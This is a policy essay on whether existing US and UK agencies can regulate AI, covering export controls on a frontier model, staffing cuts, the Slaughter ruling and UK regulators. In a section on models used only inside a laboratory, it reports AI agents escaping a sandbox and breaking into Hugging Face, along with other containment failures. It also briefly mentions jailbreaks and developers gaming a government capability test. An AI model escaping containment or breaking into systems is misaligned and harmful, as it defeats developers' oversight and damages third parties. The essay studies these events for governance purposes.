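Someone who uses Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that someone would need to run a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call the answer a release of the model. BIS's past statements support this. In 2016 it explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it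 told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. After *Loper Bright*, a court would owe no deference to the department's new reading and could weigh the earlier ones against it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle doubt about what existing law allows.

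Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers let a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities, giving it access starts to resemble transferring the technology. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers use distillation this way. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the running version as a deemed export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is easier than reconstructing source code. Even then, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to stop bulk questioning without restricting ordinary foreign users.

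Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that a model's answer might itself be an export if it gives instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model and named no controlled items that its answers would help to build.

| What Commerce could try to control | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
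|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | Commerce must connect each answer to a controlled item |
| All access to the model | Every foreign user and employee | BIS has treated remote use as a service, not an export |

Controlling the weights has the firmest legal basis but would have done nothing about jailbreaks by the public. Rozenshtein adds that it might have barred some of the researchers who could fix the problem.

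### Other powers and the lawsuit

Commerce could have put the models on its published control list, but the list had no category for them. A Biden administration rule had created one for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category for new technologies, with published technical thresholds. Every developer would then have known whether its models were controlled, though Commerce would first have had to set the thresholds.

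The Treasury Department has broader powers in some respects. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), it can restrict many dealings with foreigners, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred it from using this law against "informational materials", an exemption meant to protect the free exchange of ideas, and a chatbot's answers may qualify. An existing emergency order on communications technology also fits poorly, because it mainly concerns foreign technology entering the United States. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single set of powers clearly supported what the government did.

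A court could have settled the matter. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Such cases are hard to win. The Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency, so a company generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

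Legion dropped the case once access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. In it, one of the firm's lawyers says that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". With the case dropped, the legality of the June letter remains an open question. The same thing could easily happen again, because companies harmed by a restriction will have little reason to keep paying lawyers if the government lifts it within a few weeks.

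### Quick action with a borrowed power

Defenders of existing agencies can fairly count the June episode as a success in some ways. Officials learned of a possible danger from a new technology, found a law that might apply, and got the product off the market the day they sent the letter. NHTSA's throttle standard and California's rules for driverless cars changed far more slowly. Commerce also loosened the restriction as it learned more, first letting organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 and then lifting the controls in return for commitments from the company.

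However, the letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, even though an American criminal with a working jailbreak could do as much damage as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. A developer that could check it might have complied in full and kept selling the model to Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop all use of Fable and knew that its order would do so. If so, the government used an export law to order what was in effect a domestic recall.

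The lack of published standards also meant that other developers could not tell what would bring them a similar letter. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated that decision after the June letter. Officials may have acted purely out of concern for security, but they have no good way to prove it without a published test that applies to every company.

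Critics of the June order disagree about what should replace it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has flaws that need patching, and raises the concern that the government could switch off a product whenever someone reports one. Anthropic, Transformer and Rozenshtein accept that the government may need to block a dangerous model, but object to its doing so without a law that sets the standards and procedure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

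The response was also fast because Anthropic obeyed within hours, without waiting for a judge to say whether it had to. A legally doubtful order can work well against a firm that fears criminal penalties and wants good relations with the government, but it might fail against one that went straight to court.

It would fail completely against an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it kept the weights on its own servers. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

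### The undisclosed framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On September 1, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the scheme's legal basis.

The government answered on October 30 that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of documents that the government had to provide. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model before its release. The earliest is dated June 25, so officials were already approving partners more than a month before the framework was finished.

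Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework. The government listed one record, a draft executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged. The draft may well contain a careful legal analysis, but an executive order can't give the president a power that Congress has not granted.

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. If the NSA published its test, hostile governments would learn which abilities American officials fear most, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the basic terms, such as what a company agrees to do and how it can object to a decision. The FAA, for example, publishes its procedure for certifying aircraft but keeps some of airliners' security features confidential.

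It is hard to say how voluntary the scheme is. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing fits, but OpenAI may also have wanted the government's goodwill for other reasons. Just Security suggests that the arrangement could benefit large developers, who would help write the rules and choose who gets early access, while smaller competitors would not. The order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model may stay with the partners before public release.

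The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in one respect, because the NSA's test measures hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

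*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that a compulsory system would need a government test for dangerous capabilities, and the order creates one. Congress could later build on that test, and members have already introduced bills to regulate frontier models.

### Models used only inside a laboratory

Accidents can happen before a model is released, when its developer may spend months using it to write code or help build the next model. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within a few weeks Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI.

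The executive order helps little with such cases. Developers may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, but the 30 days of access come before a planned release to partners, so they would not apply to a model that a company kept for its own use.

The main federal hacking statute punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and Trump's order told prosecutors to give priority to cases in which people use AI to do this. If an AI agent breaks into another company's system even though its developer tried to contain it, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone intended the break-in. The victim could sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done.

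Export law does apply inside the laboratory. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, even in the United States, but allowed their American colleagues to continue. Since a model is just as likely to escape from an American's experiment, a rule based on nationality does nothing to prevent a loss of control.

A consumer regulator such as the FTC would have trouble acting before a product's release, because no customer has bought or used it yet. Workplace safety law protects a laboratory's employees, but not the people outside it, who are most at risk from an escaped agent. After a serious accident, an agency might persuade a court to read its statute more broadly. But it would need clearer authority than any of these laws provides to inspect a laboratory beforehand and order it to stop a dangerous experiment.

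The EU's AI Act has rules written for general-purpose models, but their reach is uncertain. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that someone stops early may not count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. Overly narrow definitions can therefore weaken a new statute as well as an old one, but European officials at least have a reporting duty to interpret and the AI Office to enforce it.

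### Everyday harms have no equivalent power

Commerce could act quickly in June because national security law, unusually, lets officials restrict a company before anyone has been harmed, without a hearing and with little explanation. These powers would not help the 5,000 qualified applicants in the earlier example, whom ten employers rejected because the employers all used the same hiring model. Those rejections don't threaten national security or involve a foreign military.

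The FTC has the most adaptable law for such cases and has applied it to AI. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that the company's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. The FTC did not need a statute on facial recognition to act. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came three years after it had stopped. The case also involved a single company whose own staff had confronted the victims.

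If many employers used the same hiring model, the FTC would have to decide whether to pursue them or the developer. Each employer could argue that it had chosen the most accurate software available, while the developer could argue that the employers made the decisions. The FTC's unfairness rule protects consumers, and a court might not count job applicants as consumers. If the agency issued a general rule for all hiring software, companies would probably challenge it under the major questions doctrine because it would affect much of the labour market.

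This doctrine makes aggregate harm especially hard to regulate. A more widespread harm requires a broader rule, and a court will demand clearer authorization for it. An agency can avoid the problem by acting against one company or one practice at a time, but then it may miss the harm the companies cause together.

Everyday harms are easier to deal with than a dangerous new model in one way, because officials rarely need to stop them within hours. Congress could give the EEOC authority over companies that sell hiring software, or give the FTC a clear duty to examine widely used models, and a delay of a year or two would do harm but would not be catastrophic. The major questions doctrine would not prevent Congress from granting these powers, because it limits only what agencies may infer from existing laws.

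## Whether agencies have the staff, information and independence

Even with new powers over hiring software, the EEOC could do little for job applicants if it had no staff who could test it, or if the president told the agency not to pursue such cases. American agencies have run into both problems since 2025. Britain, which chose to rely on its existing regulators for AI, has had more trouble with activities that none of them clearly oversees.

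### An early request for plans

By the time Montgomery urged Congress in 2023 to make every agency an AI agency, the government had tried something similar on a small scale. A 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for the technology. The White House budget office told them to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, the information they collected from companies, and any new rules they were considering. The completed plans would have shown Congress which uses of AI each agency thought it could regulate.

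The plans were due in May 2021. In late 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched the web, the agencies' own sites and a central government library, and found plans from only five of 41 agencies (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023). The health department's plan named 11 statutes and four planned regulatory actions, while the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The Commerce Department and the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA and NHTSA, had published no plan.

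The figure of 41 is an estimate, because the order did not name the agencies it covered and the researchers got no answer when they asked. The true share of agencies that complied could be higher than 12%, but the order very likely applied to the department that regulates cars and aircraft.

Lawrence and colleagues also checked 45 requirements from this order, a second order and a 2020 law. They could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27% of the requirements. Agencies had not met another 16%, and the status of the remaining 58% was unclear. (The paper gives the number carried out as 11, but its percentages and other counts imply 12.) The researchers used only public documents, so agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it.

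They mainly blame a shortage of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague instructions. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new PhD graduates in machine learning took government jobs in 2020, while 60% went into industry. Pay is one likely reason. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal salaries top out at about $250,000, a fraction of what private companies offer.

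Lawrence and colleagues allow for another explanation, that agencies neglect orders that seem remote from their main work and that nobody enforces. This would be a more serious problem for the view that existing agencies can handle long-term AI risks. More money can pay for specialists, but AI will remain a side issue for an agency whose main job is to oversee railways or banks.

These findings are now four years old, and agencies have since become more open about their own use of AI. Digital Government Hub (2026) summarizes a Brookings study that found more than 3,600 publicly reported uses of AI in the federal government, after a fivefold rise between 2023 and 2025. But an agency could use dozens of AI tools and still know little about the ones used by the companies it regulates.

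### Fewer people at four American agencies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees companies that offer mortgages, student loans and similar products, so it would deal with many harms from AI in lending. Its staff has shrunk by almost 40%, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026), a report by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress. Staffing has also fallen, but by less, at the EEOC (*Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, 2026), the FTC (according to its staffing record) and NHTSA (Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules*, 2026).

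| Agency | Field | Change in staff | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Consumer finance | 679 fewer between January 2025 and July 2026 | Almost 40% |
| NHTSA | Road vehicle safety | 790 at the 2024 peak to 554 in January 2026 | 30% |
| EEOC | Job discrimination | 2,027 in fiscal 2025 to 1,803 budgeted for fiscal 2026 | 11% |
| FTC | Unfair and deceptive business practices, competition | 1,292 in fiscal 2024 to 1,225 in fiscal 2025 | 5% |

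The EEOC and FTC figures are in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one, so the four falls are not exactly comparable. The EEOC may have lost more people than its budget figures suggest. AFGE, a union of government workers, quotes the agency's inspector general as describing a fall from about 2,170 employees to fewer than 1,700.

Staff numbers alone are a poor measure of what an agency can do. The FTC had 1,101 employees in 2019, fewer than it has had since, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that 1,100 would be enough. Godoy reported that one of his reasons was that the agency had shifted its priorities "especially away from rulemaking". That may be a sensible saving for an agency that mostly brings individual cases, but it makes the FTC less likely to write a general rule for widely used software, and aggregate harm tends to require such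 rules. Congress then cut the agency's funding by about 10% for fiscal 2026.

NHTSA had fallen behind well before it lost staff. Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all of them late. Legis1 reports that some members of Congress blame the agency's resources for its continuing delays. Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules* reports that Jonathan Morrison, then the nominee to lead NHTSA, said in 2025 that it would lose no oversight capacity.

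Some of what NHTSA has done since supports Morrison. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certification, including any decision that some federal standards don't apply to such a car. The agency is also investigating whether a Waymo software fix worked, because there were still reports of the company's driverless taxis illegally passing stopped school buses. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

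So a smaller agency can still respond quickly when the product is on public roads and one known company is responsible for it. The government is also developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), but NHTSA's record suggests that finishing them will be much harder than opening an investigation.

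The EEOC is handling more complaints with fewer staff. It received 88,201 charges of discrimination in fiscal 2025, 9% more than two years earlier. It has still kept up with individual complaints reasonably well. It resolved 90,743 charges that year and, according to Foley & Lardner's *The EEOC's Annual Reports Reflect Its Priorities and Set Future Expectations* (2026), obtained $660 million for 17,680 people, compared with $700 million the year before.

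The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rarely goes to court over discrimination that affects many people. DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Seyfarth Shaw, counted 97 discrimination lawsuits in fiscal 2026, about 70% of them on behalf of a single person. The total was about as low in fiscal 2022, at 94, and fiscal 2024, at 96, when the agency had more staff and a different president was in office. Only fiscal 2023 was much higher, at 144.

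A hiring model shared by many employers calls for another kind of case. An EEOC commissioner can start an investigation for such a case even if nobody has complained. This partly answers Smuha's objection that people often don't know software has harmed them. But the agency would need statisticians to show how the software treated different groups, and it has eliminated many of those jobs.

### When an agency is told not to act

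The statisticians left during a change of policy. American law recognizes two main forms of job discrimination: treating people differently because of their race or sex, and using a test that looks neutral but excludes one group more often without a good reason. The second form, called disparate impact, is more useful against biased software because few employers set out to buy a program that discriminates.

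In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, and the EEOC's leader, Andrea Lucas, promised to comply fully. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency then took down its guidance on how discrimination law applies to AI, including a document that encouraged employers to check whether their software disadvantaged protected groups. It also reports that the agency told its offices in a September 2025 memo to close every investigation based only on disparate impact by the end of that month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) notes that the memo allowed limited exceptions.

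In one of the closed cases, a former Amazon delivery driver had complained that strict delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks, which affected women more than men. She sued the EEOC in October 2025, arguing that the law requires it to investigate such claims.

The law against disparate impact still exists, and workers whose cases the EEOC closed can sue their employers themselves. But they have only 90 days to sue after receiving a letter from the agency, and they must pay for the investigation. Seyfarth doubts that private lawyers will take over, because large hiring cases are expensive and the victims are hard to identify. Engler's proposal to let the EEOC demand code and data from software companies would not help while the agency declines to bring the cases that need that evidence.

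The CFPB changed direction even more sharply. In 2025 and 2026 it closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases, saying they did not fit its new priorities. It has started one enforcement case since then, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past. The bureau told GAO that it made the changes to reduce the burden of regulation and stay within its legal authority.

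The bureau also plans to leave more work to states with "ample authority". This could be reasonable, but the bureau has not defined the phrase or identified the companies it will stop watching, and it has withdrawn from joint examinations and enforcement with the states. GAO asked about trends in supervision and got no answers, so Congress knows little about the effects.

Further cuts at the CFPB depend on the courts and the Senate. The bureau has proposed eliminating 67% of its workforce, but a federal judge put the mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The hold doesn't reopen the examinations the bureau has closed, so the employees assigned to them keep their jobs but aren't supervising anyone.

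The loss of staff has also made the bureau worse at protecting information. An audit described in Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* found that the bureau had been slow to fix serious security weaknesses and had not consistently tracked the data it held. Regulators who want to inspect AI systems will need companies' code, training data and perhaps model weights. A company would have a fair reason to resist giving them to an agency that couldn't keep them safe.

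### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For most of the past century, Congress could give a regulatory agency some independence from the president by putting several commissioners in charge for fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for a serious failing. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in 1935, in Humphrey's Executor.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them in office would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, the grounds the statute required. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

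On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) against Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner whom President Trump had fired. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use it. The majority considered the FTC's work plainly executive because the agency makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court under some 80 statutes. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had limited the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

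The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may be an exception. The majority left that question open. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenges her removal, according to Ballotpedia.

The changes at the EEOC and the CFPB came before the decision. The Court made the CFPB's director removable at will in 2020. NHTSA and the Commerce Department's export bureau belong to ordinary departments under the president and never had this kind of independence. But at the FTC, commissioners from outside the president's party can no longer count on finishing their terms. They could not outvote the majority, but they could object in public and keep some experience in place when power changed hands.

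A president could also fire the leaders of a new AI agency for blocking a favoured company's model, even if Congress required those leaders to be experts and gave them ten-year terms. An advisory body might keep its independence, since the Court accepted that the rule need not apply to an agency with no executive power. Montgomery's proposed AI Center of Competence might qualify, but only because it would have no power to issue orders.

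The ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that its language was "exceptionally broad" and that the majority mentioned no exception for the laws protecting these employees, although other precedents do protect them. If those protections weakened, a government engineer who found a dangerous flaw in a politically important model could have reason to fear reporting it.

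Supporters of the ruling see independence as a way for agencies to avoid responsibility. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years before dropping the case. Voters have no direct way to remove a commissioner, as they do a president, and the foundation, which favours limited government, argued that presidential control would give the public more say over such agencies.

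Presidential control could also help with harms that fall under more than one agency, because the president would not have to wait for independent agencies to agree on which of them was responsible. A president worried about faulty hiring and lending software could tell the EEOC, the FTC and the CFPB to investigate together, and fire any agency head who refused.

But the next president could cancel the project. This is a particular problem for long-term risks, because preparing for them takes years and usually brings no visible benefit before the next election. A president can't repeal a statute alone, so after *Slaughter* a duty that Congress writes in detail will protect such work better than a commissioner's fixed term. That protection is still limited, because an agency can close cases under a law that remains in force, as the EEOC did.

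### Britain's trial of the existing-agency view

Britain has tested using existing agencies to regulate AI more fully than the United States has, because its government chose this approach openly and tried to make the regulators work together. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the choice to at least 2018, when a House of Lords committee judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and considered existing regulation sufficient.

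The UK government's 2021 AI strategy warned that separate regulators might contradict one another or burden companies with overlapping demands. Regulators had already set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 to share what they learned and avoid duplication. Its members were the regulators for communications (Ofcom), competition, data protection and financial conduct. The government also chose Ofcom to regulate online safety instead of creating the new regulator it had first proposed.

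In July 2022 a policy paper told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". That instruction suits a government that wants to spare companies pointless rules. But nearly every long-term risk is hypothetical until it happens, so a cautious official could easily read it as a reason not to prepare.

The government confirmed the approach in a white paper in March 2023. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It created no new regulator and at first gave the principles no legal force. A central team in government would watch for risks across the economy and help the regulators coordinate. In February 2024 the government added £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, which would be less than £1 million each if shared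 among a dozen regulators.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in 2023 that the principles would cover only the parts of the economy with a regulator able to apply them. It pointed to recruitment, which no British regulator monitors comprehensively, and to parts of the public sector. Ofcom can apply a fairness principle to broadcasters, but it was unclear who would apply it to a company that sells software for ranking CVs.

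British regulators did better than American agencies at publishing their plans for AI. In 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish plans that covered the risks in their fields and the skills they lacked. Many did so that spring, including Ofcom and the financial regulators. The American order had asked for something similar, but 18 months after its deadline Lawrence and colleagues could find only five plans. The British request went to named regulators, which made it clearer who had to answer.

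Frontier models remained outside the arrangement. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the UK government set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to study the risks of advanced AI, but did not regulate the development of frontier models. The institute can test a model if the developer cooperates, but it has no legal power to stop a release. The government elected in 2024 promised to close this gap but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

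They recommend a new regulator for the most advanced AI development, with flexible principles instead of detailed rules. They would keep existing regulators for most other purposes, and expect them to have a "limited but important role" if AI seriously disrupts the labour market. They find that the government's current approach leaves out the companies building the most powerful models. This criticism is significant because it comes from researchers who accept much of that approach and credit Britain with leading international work on AI safety.

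Ritchie and colleagues also call for updated law on discrimination and on AI agents. One difficulty agents create for a country with separate regulators is that a single agent can work in several fields at once. Suppose a household's agent takes out a loan, switches the energy tariff and signs a phone contract, and the same fault makes it choose badly each time. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the loan, Ofgem the energy supplier and Ofcom the phone company. Each regulator might see only a minor complaint, and Ofgem was not among the four founders of the cooperation forum.

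The other difficulty is proving intent, as with the American hacking statute. Fraud in English law requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause someone a loss. If a seller's agent invents a false claim about a product because such claims increase sales, the seller may never have intended it or known about it. Even if a court found the seller careless, that would not be enough for fraud. More staff would not enable a regulator to change the offence, but Parliament could make companies responsible for what their agents do, regardless of intent.

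### Two financial regulators that looked ahead

In January 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began reviewing AI's long-term effects on retail finance, which includes the loans, savings and insurance that ordinary people buy. The review looks to 2030 and beyond, and considers AI systems that act more independently than current ones. Defenders of existing agencies can cite it as an example of a regulator using the industry knowledge that they say matters most to study risks before all the harms appear.

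The FCA's responsibilities suit the task because Parliament has told it to protect consumers, keep markets honest and promote competition, and AI agents that choose people's loans could affect all three. If the review finds a problem with those loans, the FCA can change its own rules for lenders. But it would have much less power if the same agents caused harm in hiring or housing.

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing to pay for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. The warning is closer to the kind of oversight recommended in the broader-institutions objection. Each loan might look sound to its lender, but the danger comes from many lenders relying on the same expectation that AI will be profitable.

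The Bank looks for such dangers because that is part of its job. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created a Financial Policy Committee within the Bank to find and reduce risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee can make British banks hold more capital, which helps them absorb losses, and it can recommend action to other regulators. A regulator that only checked whether each bank followed the rules would have had less reason to add up the borrowing.

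That mandate probably explains much, but not all, of the difference. Central banks also have detailed data, many economists and a long habit of publishing forecasts. Debt is easier to measure than most harms from AI, since a loan has an amount and a due date. Making another agency responsible for the whole labour market would not automatically give it anything as easy to measure.

Even within finance, the Bank's powers are limited. It can strengthen British banks against a fall in the value of AI companies, but it can't tell American technology companies to borrow less. Its committee is concerned with financial stability, so it would have no reason to object if AI made companies very profitable and lenders safer while workers' share of income fell.

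### Which failures money could cure

If legislators doubled the budget of every agency described here, NHTSA could hire the engineers and lawyers it needs to finish more of its overdue rules. The EEOC could afford statisticians again, and the CFPB could repair its computer security. British regulators could recruit people who understand how models work, though they would still have to compete with AI companies' salaries. In some cases, these improvements would determine whether an agency noticed a harm at all.

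Extra money would not reopen the EEOC's disparate-impact cases or the CFPB's abandoned examinations, because the agencies' leaders chose to stop that work and would spend larger budgets on the work they preferred. A later president could reverse the policies within weeks, but rebuilding the teams and finding evidence for the closed cases would take longer.

More funding also would not help where no agency has the authority to act. With twice the staff, the FCA still could not regulate recruitment software, and the AI Security Institute still could not block a dangerous model. Even with ample funding and determined leadership, the EEOC would have no obvious claim to bring over a hiring model used by many employers that rejected the same people everywhere but treated every protected group alike.

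When an agency does nothing, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it lacks staff, lacks authority or has orders not to act. One way to find out is to ask each agency to publish what it could do about a particular harm and what prevents it from doing so. The American plans due in 2021 would have answered part of that question if more than a handful of agencies had written them.

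## Whether institutions can be built after a risk arrives

Agencies that lack powers or staff today could still gain them later, and much of the case for relying on existing agencies depends on this. Waiting works if the harm grows slowly, someone notices it early, a new rule or agency doesn't take too long to create, and people can repair the damage done in the meantime.

### A race between harm and response

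Suppose a faulty system is harming 1,000 people a month when a regulator first notices it. The federal rules in the study that Engler cites took an average of four years. How many people the system is harming each month when the rule takes effect depends heavily on how fast the harm grows:

| Harm doubles every | Rule takes 4 years | Rule takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2,000 | About 1,400 |
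| 1 year | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 months | 256,000 | 16,000 |

Halving the delay reduces the monthly harm by about 30% in the slowest case and 94% in the fastest. Noticing the harm two years earlier would help as much as finishing the rule two years sooner. No real harm keeps doubling forever, but a regulator that handles slow problems well may still fail badly with fast ones.

Legislators often notice a problem only after someone complains, which *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (Kreps, 2024) describes as oversight by fire alarm. In 2007, for example, a privacy researcher discovered that Facebook's Beacon feature was recording what people did on other websites and telling their friends what they had bought. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition, and within weeks Facebook let users turn the feature off. The complaints worked because users could easily understand what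 had happened. But people don't always complain when they are harmed, and most of those whom Michigan's computer wrongly accused of fraud never appealed.

Accidents at AI companies can also stay hidden for a while. LawAI notes that a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, like the RubyGems incident, became public only after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Some damage can be repaired afterwards, as when Michigan refunded money, although many people had gone without it for years. But nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, or bring back people killed by a biological weapon. A late rule may do very little good against such harms.

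The initial strength of safeguards matters as well as how quickly they improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares what AI systems can do with society's capacity to control them. Capabilities could grow faster than control for some time without danger if existing safeguards were stronger than needed, but if the safeguards were already too weak, keeping pace with capabilities would not be enough.

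### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling a new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) suggests AI may be the clearest example yet, because many of its social risks are hard to foresee until companies use it on a large scale.

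Hiring software is an example of this dilemma. When only three employers use a model, a regulator can hardly tell whether the mistakes they share will ever matter. By the time 30,000 use it, the regulator can measure those mistakes, but the employers may have dismissed the recruiters who used to read the applications.

Early attempts at regulation have also failed. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

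The dilemma applies to institutions too. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that institutions are hard to change once governments have set them up, so early design choices can limit what governments can do later. But she also notes that governments facing a surprise tend to use the institutions they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. Choosing not to build an institution may therefore also limit a government's later options.

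Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, that would favour laws that let an agency update technical definitions over laws that fix them in the statute. But flexible wording is not enough. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in 2024, few of them from industry, and found broad agreement that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on how well officials carried it out and enforced it than on its scope or technical details.

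### The case for waiting: slow adoption

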